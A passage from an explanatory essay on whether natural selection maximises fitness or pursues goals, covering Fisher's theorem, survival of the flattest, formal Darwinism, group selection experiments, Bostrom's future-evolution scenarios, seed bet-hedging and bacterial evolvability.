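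Frank and Slatkin illustrate this with a puzzle about birds. In many species, females that lay more eggs would leave more descendants, and clutch size is partly inherited, yet the average clutch size is apparently not increasing. In one model they discuss, a bird's clutch size depends on the size of its territory, and aggressive birds hold larger territories.

Suppose 100 pairs share 100 hectares and each pair lays four eggs per hectare it holds. Half the pairs are timid and hold half a hectare each, so they lay two eggs. The other half are aggressive and hold one and a half hectares each, so they lay six. The average clutch is four. If the young take after their parents, all eggs are equally likely to survive, and there is still room for only 100 pairs, the next generation has 25 timid pairs and 75 aggressive ones. At the old territory sizes, the average clutch would now be five. This rise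 of one egg matches the theorem, which divides the variance (4) by the mean (4). But those territories would take up 125 hectares, and there are only 100. Every territory and every clutch therefore shrinks by a fifth, and the average is four eggs again.

On Price's reading, the theorem counts the egg that the population gained but leaves out the egg it lost. Fisher called such losses the deterioration of the environment, and he counted the frequencies of other genes as part of the environment, along with weather and crowding. Read this way, the theorem is exact, as Fisher claimed, but it cannot be used to predict whether mean fitness will rise. This disappointed Price, because the standard of fitness shifts from one generation to the next, and he thought a theorem about fitness measured against a fixed standard would have been much more interesting.

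Others value the partial change. Frank and Slatkin think it leads biologists to ask how selection alters the conditions it acts under, as with the birds. The Oxford zoologist Alan Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that Fisher explained it badly but had a robust and simple intuition.

Birch objects that the partial change is not the change that selection causes. Selection made aggressive birds common, which shrank the birds' territories, so selection caused the loss of an egg as well as the gain. Birch also rejects the reply that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, arguing that where the effects of genes depend on how common they are, selection cannot act without changing the environment in this broad sense. On this view, the reply merely excludes the cases in which mean fitness fails to rise. Birch seems right. The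 theorem remains true and may be useful, but it does not show that selection steadily raises mean fitness while other forces hide the effect.

### Survival of the flattest

The type with the highest fitness may not prevail, even when each type's fitness stays constant, because success over many generations also depends on what its offspring are like. Suppose one type of virus makes 2 copies of itself per generation, but mutations make half of them unviable. A slower type makes 1.5 copies, of which 90 per cent are viable. The fast type then has 2 × 0.5 = 1 viable copy and the slow type has 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. If they start in equal numbers, the slow type outnumbers the fast one by about 20 to 1 after ten generations. If mutation were rarer, so that 95 per cent of the fast type's copies and 99 per cent of the slow type's were viable, the fast type would win with 1.9 viable copies against 1.485.

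Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, after the shape of the landscape around each type. The fast type is on a high, narrow peak, where most mutants land far below their parent. The slow type is on a lower but broader hill, where mutants are nearly as fit as their parent. Harris gives a formula for how much fitness a population loses in this way. If peaks are bell-shaped and genotypes can vary in *d* independent directions, a settled population has a mean fitness of

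*f* × [2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))]^(*d*/2)

where *f* is the fitness at the top and *ν* is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the square of the peak's width. With two directions, the population keeps half the fitness of its peak when *ν* is 1/2 and nine tenths when *ν* is 1/90. For the slow virus to do as well as in the example, its hill would have to be nearly seven times as wide as the fast one's peak.

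*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports a test with computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common type that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that evolved at the higher rate. When the researchers made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower type won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

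Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same reversal in a virus that infects animals. They grew two populations, A and B, for about 100 generations in identical conditions, then estimated the fitness of 1,000 individuals from each. A contained the fittest viruses but also many very unfit ones, while most of B had intermediate fitness. When they put the two together in equal numbers, A won. A's advantage shrank as they increased the dose of a drug that causes mutations, and B won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second drug had a similar effect.

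After treatment with the first drug, B still carried more mutations than A, so its advantage probably did not come from keeping the drug out of its genes. The researchers also bred 24 lines from each population with as little selection as possible, so that harmful mutations built up. They estimated that the average harmful mutation reduced fitness by 44 per cent in A and by 6 per cent in B. B therefore had the advantage because its mutations did less harm. At the virus's natural mutation rate, however, the faster population won, so the experiment shows only that selection can favour robustness when mutation is unusually frequent.

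Whether "flattest" is the opposite of "fittest" depends on how one measures fitness. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) defines a type's effective fitness as its replication rate multiplied by the share of its copies that are accurate. By this measure the slow virus was fitter from the start, and mean fitness rises as it takes over. The result does contradict the simpler idea that selection favours whichever individuals reproduce fastest. In Wilke and Adami's (2003) account, a population can raise its average fitness while its members become slower at replicating.

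### Organisms that act as if maximising fitness

Biologists who study animal behaviour ask which of an animal's possible courses of action would leave it the most descendants, and they often find that animals do something close to this. They rarely ask whether a population's mean fitness is rising. Grafen has tried to give this way of studying behaviour a mathematical foundation, in a programme he calls formal Darwinism. He stresses in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014) that biologists who speak of maximising fitness do not mean that a population climbs a slope or that some quantity always goes up. Moran's result and the hawks and doves are therefore not direct counterexamples to what he wants to show.

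Grafen connects the Price equation, which describes how gene frequencies change, to a mathematical tool that economists use to model rational choice. The tool consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximise. For organisms, the options are the traits they might feasibly have, and the quantity is their expected fitness relative to the population's average.

He proved four links between the two. Take birds that could lay three, four or five eggs, and suppose that four leaves the most surviving young:

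- If every bird lays four, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and neither of the other clutch sizes would spread if it appeared.
- If every bird lays three, there is again nothing for selection to act on, but a bird that laid four would have an advantage.
- If some birds lay three and some four, genes change in frequency according to how strongly they go with higher fitness.
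- If there are no differences in fitness and no feasible alternative would spread, then every bird must already be laying four.

Grafen first proved these links in 2002, assuming that organisms did not affect one another's fitness. In 2006 he extended them to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise. This suggests that organisms look designed to maximise their inclusive fitness rather than just the number of their own offspring.

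The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that each parent passes on its genes fairly, which excludes the fruit flies whose X chromosome eliminates sperm carrying a Y. They also assume that every individual faces the same problem, with the same options leading to the same results. Finally, the best option must not depend on how common the options are, which excludes the hawk-dove game. One proposal relaxes this last assumption by treating the present mix of strategies as part of every individual's environment, but the best strategy may then change from one generation to the next.

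Birch's deeper objection applies even if the assumptions hold. Behavioural biologists want to know whether populations stabilise when every member is doing the best it can, and the links don't show this. For example, in regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection from the disease. People with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia, and people with none lack the protection. Selection therefore keeps both versions of the gene in the population. The population is stable, but in every generation many of its members have lower fitness than others.

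Conversely, a perfectly adapted population may not stay that way. Suppose everyone had exactly one copy. Everyone would have the best trait, there would be no differences in fitness, and no feasible alternative would be an improvement. But a quarter of their children would have two copies and a quarter would have none. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases. They do not contradict his links, because the links describe a population at one moment.

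A population may also never settle. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills ordinary strains. A resistant strain that makes no toxin grows faster than the toxin producers, because making the toxin slows growth. Ordinary bacteria grow faster still, because resistance slows growth too, and once they are common the toxin producers can spread again. At each stage the spreading strain is fitter than the one it replaces, but the cycle can continue indefinitely without the bacteria getting closer to an optimum.

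Genetic obstacles may be temporary. The theorist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. The sickle-cell population might be at one of these early stops, since a new mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could spread to everyone. Hammerstein argued that the final stop would be a Nash equilibrium. But a population reaches it only if suitable mutations arise and conditions stay the same for long enough, and biologists can't establish either from mathematics alone.

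Birch concludes that biologists should stop looking for a universal law of maximisation and look instead for conditions under which selection produces the best feasible trait. If an animal's behaviour is close to optimal, those conditions may have held among its ancestors, and researchers can look for independent evidence that they did. Birch's proposal leaves the study of adaptation largely intact, but biologists would have to find out whether a species' trait is optimal rather than assume it is because the species evolved.

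Okasha came to a similar view in a 2018 book. In the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, he argues that selection pushes a population uphill only under particular conditions, and even then usually not by the steepest route, so it is misleading to liken selection to goal-directed choice. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguishes treating an organism as an agent pursuing fitness from treating selection itself as an agent choosing between alternatives, and one can be justified when the other is not. In the half-hawk population, it makes sense to say that each animal is doing the best it can against the others, but not that selection chose the mixture for the population's benefit.

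### Is selection itself goal-directed?

The biologist Daniel McShea disagrees with the conventional view that evolution has no goals. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023), he argues that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed, such as the increase in body size over the history of life, would be goal-directed to some degree, though he does not think any mind or intention guides them.

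McShea looks for two kinds of behaviour. Something is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic if it can find that course from many starting points. A sea turtle swimming back to the beach where it hatched is both, because it corrects its course when a current carries it away and can set out from places hundreds of miles apart. McShea's field theory attributes this to something larger that surrounds the turtle, here the earth's magnetic field, which can guide it wherever it goes. The turtle needs a brain to use the field, but its brain could not find the beach without the field. Because the field exists now, the theory can explain the turtle's return without a future event causing its present behaviour.

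McShea thinks a species can be guided by its surroundings in the same way. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra, where there were probably no predators. They could feed and nest safely on the ground, and if they flew, the wind might blow them out to sea. Over many generations they lost the ability to fly. The sea later rose over the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, more rails from Madagascar settled there, and they too became flightless. McShea sees the island's ecology as a field that twice directed a population to the same result.

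By these standards a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is also slightly goal-directed. Many philosophers would take that as a refutation, but McShea is not offering a definition. He regards persistence and plasticity as typical signs of goal-directedness, which comes in degrees, and the marble has very little of it. He also accepts the criticism that his account of the rails restates natural selection in other words. His aim is to show that selection has the same structure as other processes that people already call goal-directed.

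A population of hawks and doves also seems to show McShea's signs of having a goal. If chance raised the share of hawks to 60 per cent, doves would do better and become more common, and if it fell to 40 per cent, hawks would. From almost any starting mixture, the population moves towards half hawks and half doves. Yet reaching that goal leaves every animal worse off than it would be in a population of doves. Reaching their goal may also have harmed the rails, since birds that could still fly might have escaped when the sea rose.

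One can also rule out goals by definition, counting a process as natural selection only if traits spread because of their effects on survival and reproduction, and not because anyone is aiming at a result. This usefully distinguishes the downs outside Huxley's garden from the breeder who turns wild kale into cabbage. But it excludes only goals that somebody has in mind, and McShea agrees that evolution has none of those. A stricter definition could exclude persistence and plasticity too, but biologists would then need another word for what the rails' two losses of flight have in common. The disagreement is therefore largely about how widely to use the word "goal". On either usage, a biologist who wants to know where a population is heading has to study its genes, its surroundings and the behaviour of its members.

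## 1966 to 2008: why selection does not favour what people value

### Animals that seem to restrain their breeding

Predators that breed too fast can eat all their prey and then starve. In the early 1960s, some biologists believed that evolution had equipped animals to avoid this. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the fullest case in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He thought that animals used mass gatherings, such as the evening flights of starlings, to gauge how crowded they were, and bred less when food was likely to run short. In this view, as *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) explains, groups inherit differences in how much their members limit their own breeding. Groups that limit it more are less likely to strip their food supply and die out, so over time they replace the others.

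The idea spread from zoology to anthropology. Tooby (2023), in *On the False Allure of Group Selection*, recalls that Marvin Harris explained warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control that selection among groups had produced.

The American biologist George Williams attacked this way of thinking in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Suppose some foxes show restraint by having fewer cubs than they could feed. Unrestrained foxes share the rabbits this leaves alive and raise more cubs on them, so the restrained type becomes rarer within each group. Groups also die out or replace one another far more slowly than individuals do, so the unrestrained type has plenty of time to take over.

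Williams argued that biologists should not treat a benefit to a group as evidence that a trait evolved to provide it. A herd of deer is fast because each deer's speed helps that deer escape. He also explained apparent restraint in breeding by its benefit to the individual, rather than by a need to spare the food supply. If each of eight small eggs has a 30 per cent chance of producing a surviving chick and each of four large eggs has a 75 per cent chance, a bird that lays four can expect three surviving chicks, against 2.4 for a bird that lays eight.

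Selection among groups can still favour restraint in principle. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, gives the condition as

*C*/*B* < *F*

where *C* is the cost to the animal that holds back, *B* is the benefit to its neighbours, and *F* is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. If holding back costs a fox one cub and the spared rabbits feed two more cubs nearby, *C*/*B* is one half. The trait then spreads only if neighbouring foxes are, on average, more closely related than full sisters in most animals.

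Yudkowsky also cites a simulation of 25-member groups. Selfless behaviour reduced an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, but wholly selfless groups were twice as fit as wholly selfish ones. Migrants from other groups filled a fifth of the places left by deaths. Both selfless and selfish types survived, but the selfless type disappeared when the groups had 50 members or the reduction in fitness was 6 per cent. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, most biologists think the right conditions are too rare for this kind of selection to explain much cooperation in nature.

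There is at least one plausible natural case of selection between groups. Some male mice carry one copy of a gene variant, called *t*, that gets into 85 to 95 per cent of their sperm instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile. According to Sinervo, the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that the variant should reach a frequency of 70 per cent, but the observed frequency was 36 per cent. Mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and if both are sterile, the group dies out along with its copies of *t*.

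### Wade's flour beetles

The biologist Michael Wade created strong selection among groups of flour beetles in the laboratory (Wade 1976, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*). He kept sets of 48 populations, starting each with 16 adults, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one set he used the largest populations to found the next round, and in another he used the smallest. In a control set each population founded its own successor, so only selection within populations could act.

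Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds of selection, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls fell from more than 200 adults to about 50.

The decline in the control populations counts against the idea that populations naturally come to serve their members' common good. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young. Goldsby and colleagues point out that a cannibal may gain an advantage within its population, even though a population of cannibals will probably be small. Inbreeding may have added to the decline, since each population restarted from only 16 beetles. Wade's selection for large populations seems mainly to have prevented this decline.

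Wade then measured nine traits that could affect population size, to find out how the smallest populations had become small. Some had become more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. He had selected for a low number of adults, and each of these changes reduced that number.

Yudkowsky's essay made the experiment well known among people who write about AI, but it simplifies the result. In his telling, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Wade's paper does not appear to report any preference for females, and cannibalism was only one of the ways populations shrank. The lines that laid fewer eggs came fairly close to what Wynne-Edwards had imagined, although it took selection by an experimenter to produce them. The experiment shows that knowing only that selection favours small groups is not enough to predict whether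 the beetles will lay fewer eggs or eat more of them. It does not show that selection favours cruel solutions.

Breeders have also obtained the opposite of what they selected for. *Experimental studies of group selection* reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and that selecting beetles for a high emigration rate lowered the rate. The traits depended on how individuals affected one another. For instance, a plant may grow large leaves partly by shading its neighbours, and offspring that inherit this tendency will shade one another.

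Selection among groups can produce gentler animals too. Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death. Breeders housed families of hens in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family according to how the whole group performed. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that mortality in this line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth.

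Such results have kept the debate over group selection going. In a thesis, Dimond lists 16 experiments or sets of experiments on group selection published up to 2000, 14 of which found a response. But most of the experimenters chose which groups would reproduce. Their results show that populations can respond to selection among groups, but not how often such selection is strong enough in the wild to produce a response.

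### Searching for the answer one would like

Yudkowsky used the dispute to explain how intelligent people come to expect nature to share their preferences. On his account, Wynne-Edwards and his allies started with an attractive picture, in which foxes had only as many cubs as the rabbits could support, and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. They found selection among groups, but did not ask what else it might favour. Someone who had started with the mechanism and asked how it could keep a population small would soon have thought of animals eating their neighbours' young.

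In "Anthropomorphic Optimism" (2008), he traced the mistake to the way people solve problems. Someone who wonders how to keep a fox population within its food supply thinks first of acceptable plans, and may never consider infanticide. Natural selection doesn't rank plans this way. A variant spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it, whether or not people like those effects. His earlier essay "An Alien God" (2007) gives the example of foxes that look designed to catch rabbits and rabbits that look designed to escape foxes. A single benevolent designer is unlikely to have wanted both, but selection within each species produces both.

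This diagnosis is partly a guess about other people's motives. One reader of the 2007 essay replied that biologists might have begun by trying to explain why elephants and lions have far fewer young than spiders and frogs. Yudkowsky accepted that a claim may be true even if people believe it for bad reasons. His practical advice does not depend on anyone's motives. Anyone who claims that evolution favours something they admire should say which variants leave more copies because of it, and then look for less admirable variants that would leave as many. The same advice applies to claims about complexity, intelligence and cooperation, the three things that writers have most often presented as evolution's direction.

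### Complexity and the lower limit

Life began with simple cells and now includes whales and oak trees. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex organisms could become more complex over time even if selection never favoured complexity. The earliest organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be, so their descendants could not become much simpler but could become more complex. Gould compared them to a drunkard staggering at random between the wall of a bar and a gutter. The drunkard cannot pass through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter, although he never heads for it.

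Suppose 16 lineages all start at complexity level 0, the lower limit. In each period, every lineage is equally likely to move up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of moving down. After four periods, on average, six lineages are at level 0, four at level 1, four at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. Average complexity has risen from 0 to about 1.2 and the maximum from 0 to 4, although no step favoured complexity. The lowest level is still the most common, and Gould stressed that bacteria remain the most common and varied form of life.

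If Gould's argument is right, lineages that are well above the limit should become simpler about as often as they become more complex. Gould cited work by McShea, who compared the backbones of fossil mammals with those of their descendants and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. Parasites often become much simpler. Myxozoans, for example, which are related to jellyfish and live inside fish, have shrunk to a few cells.

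Gould showed that a rise in the maximum is poor evidence of a preference for complexity, but he did not show that selection never favours it. In a review of the book, the biologist Richard Dawkins replied that evolutionary arms races can drive improvement for long periods, as when faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which in turn favour faster cheetahs. Both men can be right, since selection might push some lineages steadily towards complexity while life as a whole has no such tendency. In an experiment that Dimond describes, selection for size made yeast more complex. Researchers spun single-celled yeast in a centrifuge and bred from the heaviest, and clusters of cells evolved that reproduced by budding off new clusters.

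### When intelligence pays

Gould thought that a rerun of the history of life would be unlikely to produce anything like human beings. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued the opposite in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, though their common ancestor had nothing so elaborate. Crows and apes both make tools. Conway Morris concluded that workable biological designs are few, that evolution finds them repeatedly, and that something with human-like intelligence was almost bound to arise.

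Convergence is good evidence that certain problems have few solutions, but weaker evidence that most lineages face those problems. An eye is useful to an animal that hunts in clear water, but not to a cave fish. Human-like intelligence, with language and cumulative technology, is a poor example of convergence because it has appeared only in our own lineage and its close relatives. In 2008 the astronomer Charles Lineweaver pointed out that Australia, South America and Madagascar had each been isolated for tens of millions of years without producing anything like it.

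Selection does not always favour larger brains, partly because brains use so much energy. An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Suppose an animal gathers 100 units of food a day, needs 80 to stay alive and turns the other 20 into young. A larger brain that burns four more units leaves 16, so the animal produces a fifth fewer young. For selection to favour the larger brain, it has to bring in more than four extra units a day or raise the survival of the young by more than a quarter. It might do so where food is hidden, seasons are unpredictable or rivals are clever. Where food is easy to find and predators are absent, it may bring no benefit.

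Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) measured such a trade-off in guppies. They bred some lines for large brains and others for small ones, and after two generations brain size differed by about 9 per cent. Females with larger brains did better when tested on telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

Brains can shrink in the wild as well. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca with no large predators and limited food. Its brain was about half the size of the brains of mainland relatives of similar weight. Intelligence had presumably been useful to its ancestors, but on the island the energy needed for a larger brain was evidently more useful for other things.

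### Cooperation, within groups and against them

The journalist Robert Wright argued in *Nonzero* (2000) that both biological evolution and human history tend towards larger and more complex forms of cooperation. He reasoned that many situations are not zero-sum, so one party's gain need not be another's loss. Two hunters who share their kills, for instance, each eat more regularly than they would alone. Genes that work well together build better cells, and societies that trade over greater distances grow richer than those that do not. Wright thought that because such gains are always available to someone, organisms and societies would keep finding ways to obtain them.

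The history of life gives him some support. As Dimond recounts, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight major transitions in how living things store and pass on information. In several, separate units joined into a larger one. Most cells in an animal's body, for example, leave no descendants in the next generation of animals.

But a gain from cooperation does not by itself make cooperation spread. As the last section showed, doves all do better without hawks, yet hawks spread among them. The larger units that have lasted usually contain close relatives, like the cells of a body, or have ways of stopping members from exploiting the others, as when honeybee workers eat one another's eggs. Where such controls fail, selection favours cheats. The cells of a tumour, for example, outbreed their neighbours, and the tumour grows until it kills the body it depends on.

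Cooperation is not always admirable either. The workers in an ant colony cooperate very closely, and in some species they work together to raid other colonies and carry off the young. Wright accepted that conflict between groups had driven much of the cooperation inside them. A tendency towards larger cooperating groups may therefore be real and still make life worse for everyone outside them.

### Bostrom on the future of human evolution

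In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if this process continued among our descendants, evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms while eliminating everything that makes life worth living.

He began by questioning whether the past should reassure us. Even if evolution has so far led to creatures we value, it need not continue to do so. There is also a selection effect, because anyone who asks how strongly evolution favours intelligence must belong to a lineage in which intelligence evolved. This would be true even if intelligence appeared on only one planet in a billion billion, so we can infer little from our own ancestry about how strongly evolution favours it.

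Bostrom then distinguished what spreads from what has value. People value play, art, humour, friendship and conscious experience. On his view, these became common because they helped our ancestors, perhaps by displaying health and skill to possible mates. If they stopped helping, selection would not preserve them. Human generations are long, so their loss might take a very long time. But Bostrom considered a future in which minds run on computers and could copy themselves as fast as they could pay for hardware. Differences in how fast they multiplied would then soon matter.

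He described two ways things could go wrong. In one, copyable minds work all the time because those that rest or play earn less and so make fewer copies. Employers can inspect a mind directly, so they no longer need music or wit as a sign of ability, and the habit of producing them dies out. In the other, minds find it cheaper to buy particular mental skills than to keep their own. One firm might supply the best module for arithmetic and another the best for planning. Eventually the modules might trade with one another in a rich, technically advanced economy where no whole mind remained and perhaps nothing was conscious.

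Bostrom also distinguished between a type of agent shrinking as a share of the population and shrinking in number. Suppose two types start in equal numbers. One spends part of its income on things it enjoys and grows by 1 per cent a year, while the other spends everything on growth and grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years, the first type has fallen from half the population to less than 1 per cent, but its numbers have grown about 145-fold. Its members may be perfectly content if the law protects what they own, but they may disappear if space and energy run out and the majority can take what it wants. People who care about how much good there is, rather than its share of the total, therefore mainly need to know whether property will be secure.

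Individuals cannot remove the danger by restraining themselves, because, like Wynne-Edwards's restrained foxes, those who do leave fewer copies than those who don't. Bostrom proposed changing what the environment rewards. A tax on the type that spends everything on growth could pay for a subsidy to the other type. In the example, while the two are equally numerous, moving half a percentage point of growth from the first to the second would let both grow at 1.5 per cent, so neither would gain on the other. A society could also ban certain kinds of agent from the start. Either policy would fail if agents could move somewhere without it, so Bostrom thought it would require a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level. This might be a democratic world government, a dominant machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

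This remedy is also dangerous, because an authority strong enough to control evolution everywhere could enforce a mistake everywhere. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its subjects a better way to live. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could turn out badly, so his argument for one depends on showing that unregulated competition would be worse. The authority would also have to decide which activities are valuable, and, as Huxley and Moore had argued, it could not learn that from evolution.

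Others doubt that the competition would be so destructive, because the activities people value may remain useful for competing. Playful and curious minds might make more discoveries than minds that only work, and friendship might remain an efficient way to establish trust. Bostrom considered this possibility and replied that nobody had shown it would be true of every kind of mind that technology allows. That is fair, but nobody has shown that these advantages would disappear either, and he offered his scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts.

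Agents with foresight might also escape the trap. In a 2012 essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-term future, argued that space colonists who cared about happiness could expand almost as fast as colonists who cared only about expanding, because they could postpone happiness until the race for territory was over. Unlike foxes, intelligent agents could decide to outbreed their rivals now so that their descendants could be restrained later, but this plan would work only if their values survived copying and the race eventually ended. If some copies came to care only about expansion and could still take their neighbours' territory, colonists who stopped to enjoy their gains would again be at a disadvantage.

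## 1966 to 2025: whether selection favours keeping options open

If selection favours future freedom, lineages that keep more options open should outgrow or outlast those that keep fewer. A lineage is an ancestor and all its descendants, counted as one competitor. Biologists have studied this most closely in desert plants, whose seeds can sprout this year or in a later one, and in bacteria, whose lineages can compete for thousands of generations in a laboratory.

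### Seeds that stay in the ground

*Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) models an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. A seed that germinates grows into a plant that produces more seeds in some years than in others, then dies. A dormant seed can still germinate in any later year if it survives. Cohen worked out what share of the seeds should germinate each year for the population to grow fastest in the long run.

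Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, a germinated seed leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and every dormant seed survives. If a share *q* of the seeds germinates, a good year multiplies the number of seeds by 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and a bad year multiplies it by 1 − *q*. The average of the two is 1 + *q*, which is highest when every seed germinates. The population would then double each year on average, but the first bad year would wipe it out.

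Growth compounds from year to year, so a good year and a bad year, in either order, multiply the population by (1 + 3*q*)(1 − *q*). Over a long period about half the years are good and half are bad, so the yearly growth rate approaches the square root of this product. This long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of the two years' rates. The product equals 1 + 2*q* − 3*q*², which is highest when *q* is one third. A good year then doubles the number of seeds and a bad year removes a third of them, so the population grows by a third over the two years, or by a factor of about 1.15 a year.

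| Share that germinates | Good year | Bad year | Average | Long-run growth rate | 1,000 seeds after ten good and ten bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 | about 17,800 |
| One half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 | about 9,300 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Four fifths | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.82 | 21 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

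The average misleads because a few very lucky cases dominate it. If all seeds germinate, the expected number of descendants of one seed after 20 years is 2²⁰, or about a million. But the seed has about a trillion descendants if all 20 years are good, which has about a one in a million chance of happening. If any year is bad, it has none. *On population growth in a randomly varying environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

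The geometric mean matters here because all the seeds face the same weather. If they scattered so widely that each had its own weather, about half of the germinated seeds in a large population would succeed each year. The population would then double every year, and dormancy would only slow its growth. Dormancy also stops helping if bad years are mild enough. If a germinated seed left 0.6 seeds in a bad year instead of none, it would be best for all of them to germinate.

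Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give the best share for any version of the model in which bad years yield nothing. It is

(*pY* − *V*) / (*Y* − *V*)

where *p* is the frequency of good years, *Y* is the number of seeds a plant leaves in one, and *V* is a dormant seed's chance of surviving the year. If *pY* is smaller than *V*, no seeds should germinate. If a tenth of the dormant seeds died each year in the example above, the best share would rise from 33 to about 35 per cent, because waiting would cost more.

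Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. It makes success less variable but lowers the average. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, researchers have clearly demonstrated it in that desert's annual plants. Law and Xue also cite evidence that a smaller share of seeds germinates where conditions vary more, as the model predicts.

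This is the best case for the idea that selection favours keeping options open, since dormant seeds don't help the plant this year but may save its descendants later. But the most successful plant doesn't keep as many options open as it can. If all its seeds stayed dormant, they would all remain available for later years, but none would ever grow.

Plants would also do much better with information about the coming year than by having a fixed share of their seeds germinate each year. If every seed germinated in good years and waited in bad ones, the long-run growth rate would be 2. Law and Xue found that a seed's age can provide a little of this information. In their simulations, good spells lasted five years on average and bad spells usually lasted about five. Plants grew faster in the long run if a seed's chance of germinating depended on how long it had been dormant, because a seed that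 had waited several years was more likely to be near the end of a bad spell. Tracking age beyond the usual length of a bad spell brought almost no further gain. If each year's weather was independent of the last, age provided no information, and a fixed share was best.

The type with the higher long-run growth rate prevails over a very long time, but it is not always more likely to survive for a given number of generations. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 members and grew at randomly varying rates. When they held the long-run growth rate at 0.95, so that every population would eventually die out, populations with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations. In another example, parents divided their young between a rich but risky habitat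 and a poor but safe one. The division that gave the best chance of survival depended on the number of generations considered.

### Bacteria that fell behind and then won

Lineages may also differ in evolvability, their capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Wagner (2022) notes that biologists have speculated for decades about whether selection can favour evolvability, with little experimental evidence. A mutation that will help only later gives its bearer no advantage now, but it can still spread if the lineage that carries it lasts long enough to benefit. Biologists call this second-order selection because it favours a genetic change for its effect on later adaptation.

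Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, found a case of selection favouring the capacity to evolve further. They used an experiment in which Richard Lenski and his colleagues have grown 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* on the sugar glucose since 1988, freezing samples along the way. Woods and colleagues revived bacteria from generation 500 of one population. They chose two "eventual winners", clones with mutations that would later take over the population, and two "eventual losers", clones from lineages that would die out.

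The researchers expected the eventual winners to be fitter already, but in direct competition they were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers. If the gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have died out in about another 350 generations.

The winners might simply have been lucky enough to get a very good mutation in time. To test this, the researchers started ten new populations from each of the four clones and grew all 40 for 883 generations in the original conditions. The first mutations to spread were more beneficial in the winners' populations, but by only 1.8 percentage points, which would still have left them about 4.5 per cent behind. Further mutations closed the gap. When the researchers took one clone from each population at the end and made the winners' descendants compete with the losers', the winners' descendants were 2.1 per cent fitter on average, though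 some of them still lost.

The winners did not mutate faster. Four sequenced descendants of the winners had gained 16 mutations between them, and four descendants of the losers had gained 15. But 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners had mutations in a gene called *spoT*, and none of the 20 descended from losers did. When the researchers inserted a known *spoT* mutation into both kinds of bacteria, it greatly improved a winner and had no significant effect on a loser. They traced the difference to an earlier mutation in the losers, which had helped them improve faster at first but made the *spoT* mutation useless to them. The ancestor could also benefit from the *spoT* mutation, so the winners had kept an existing option rather than gained a new one.

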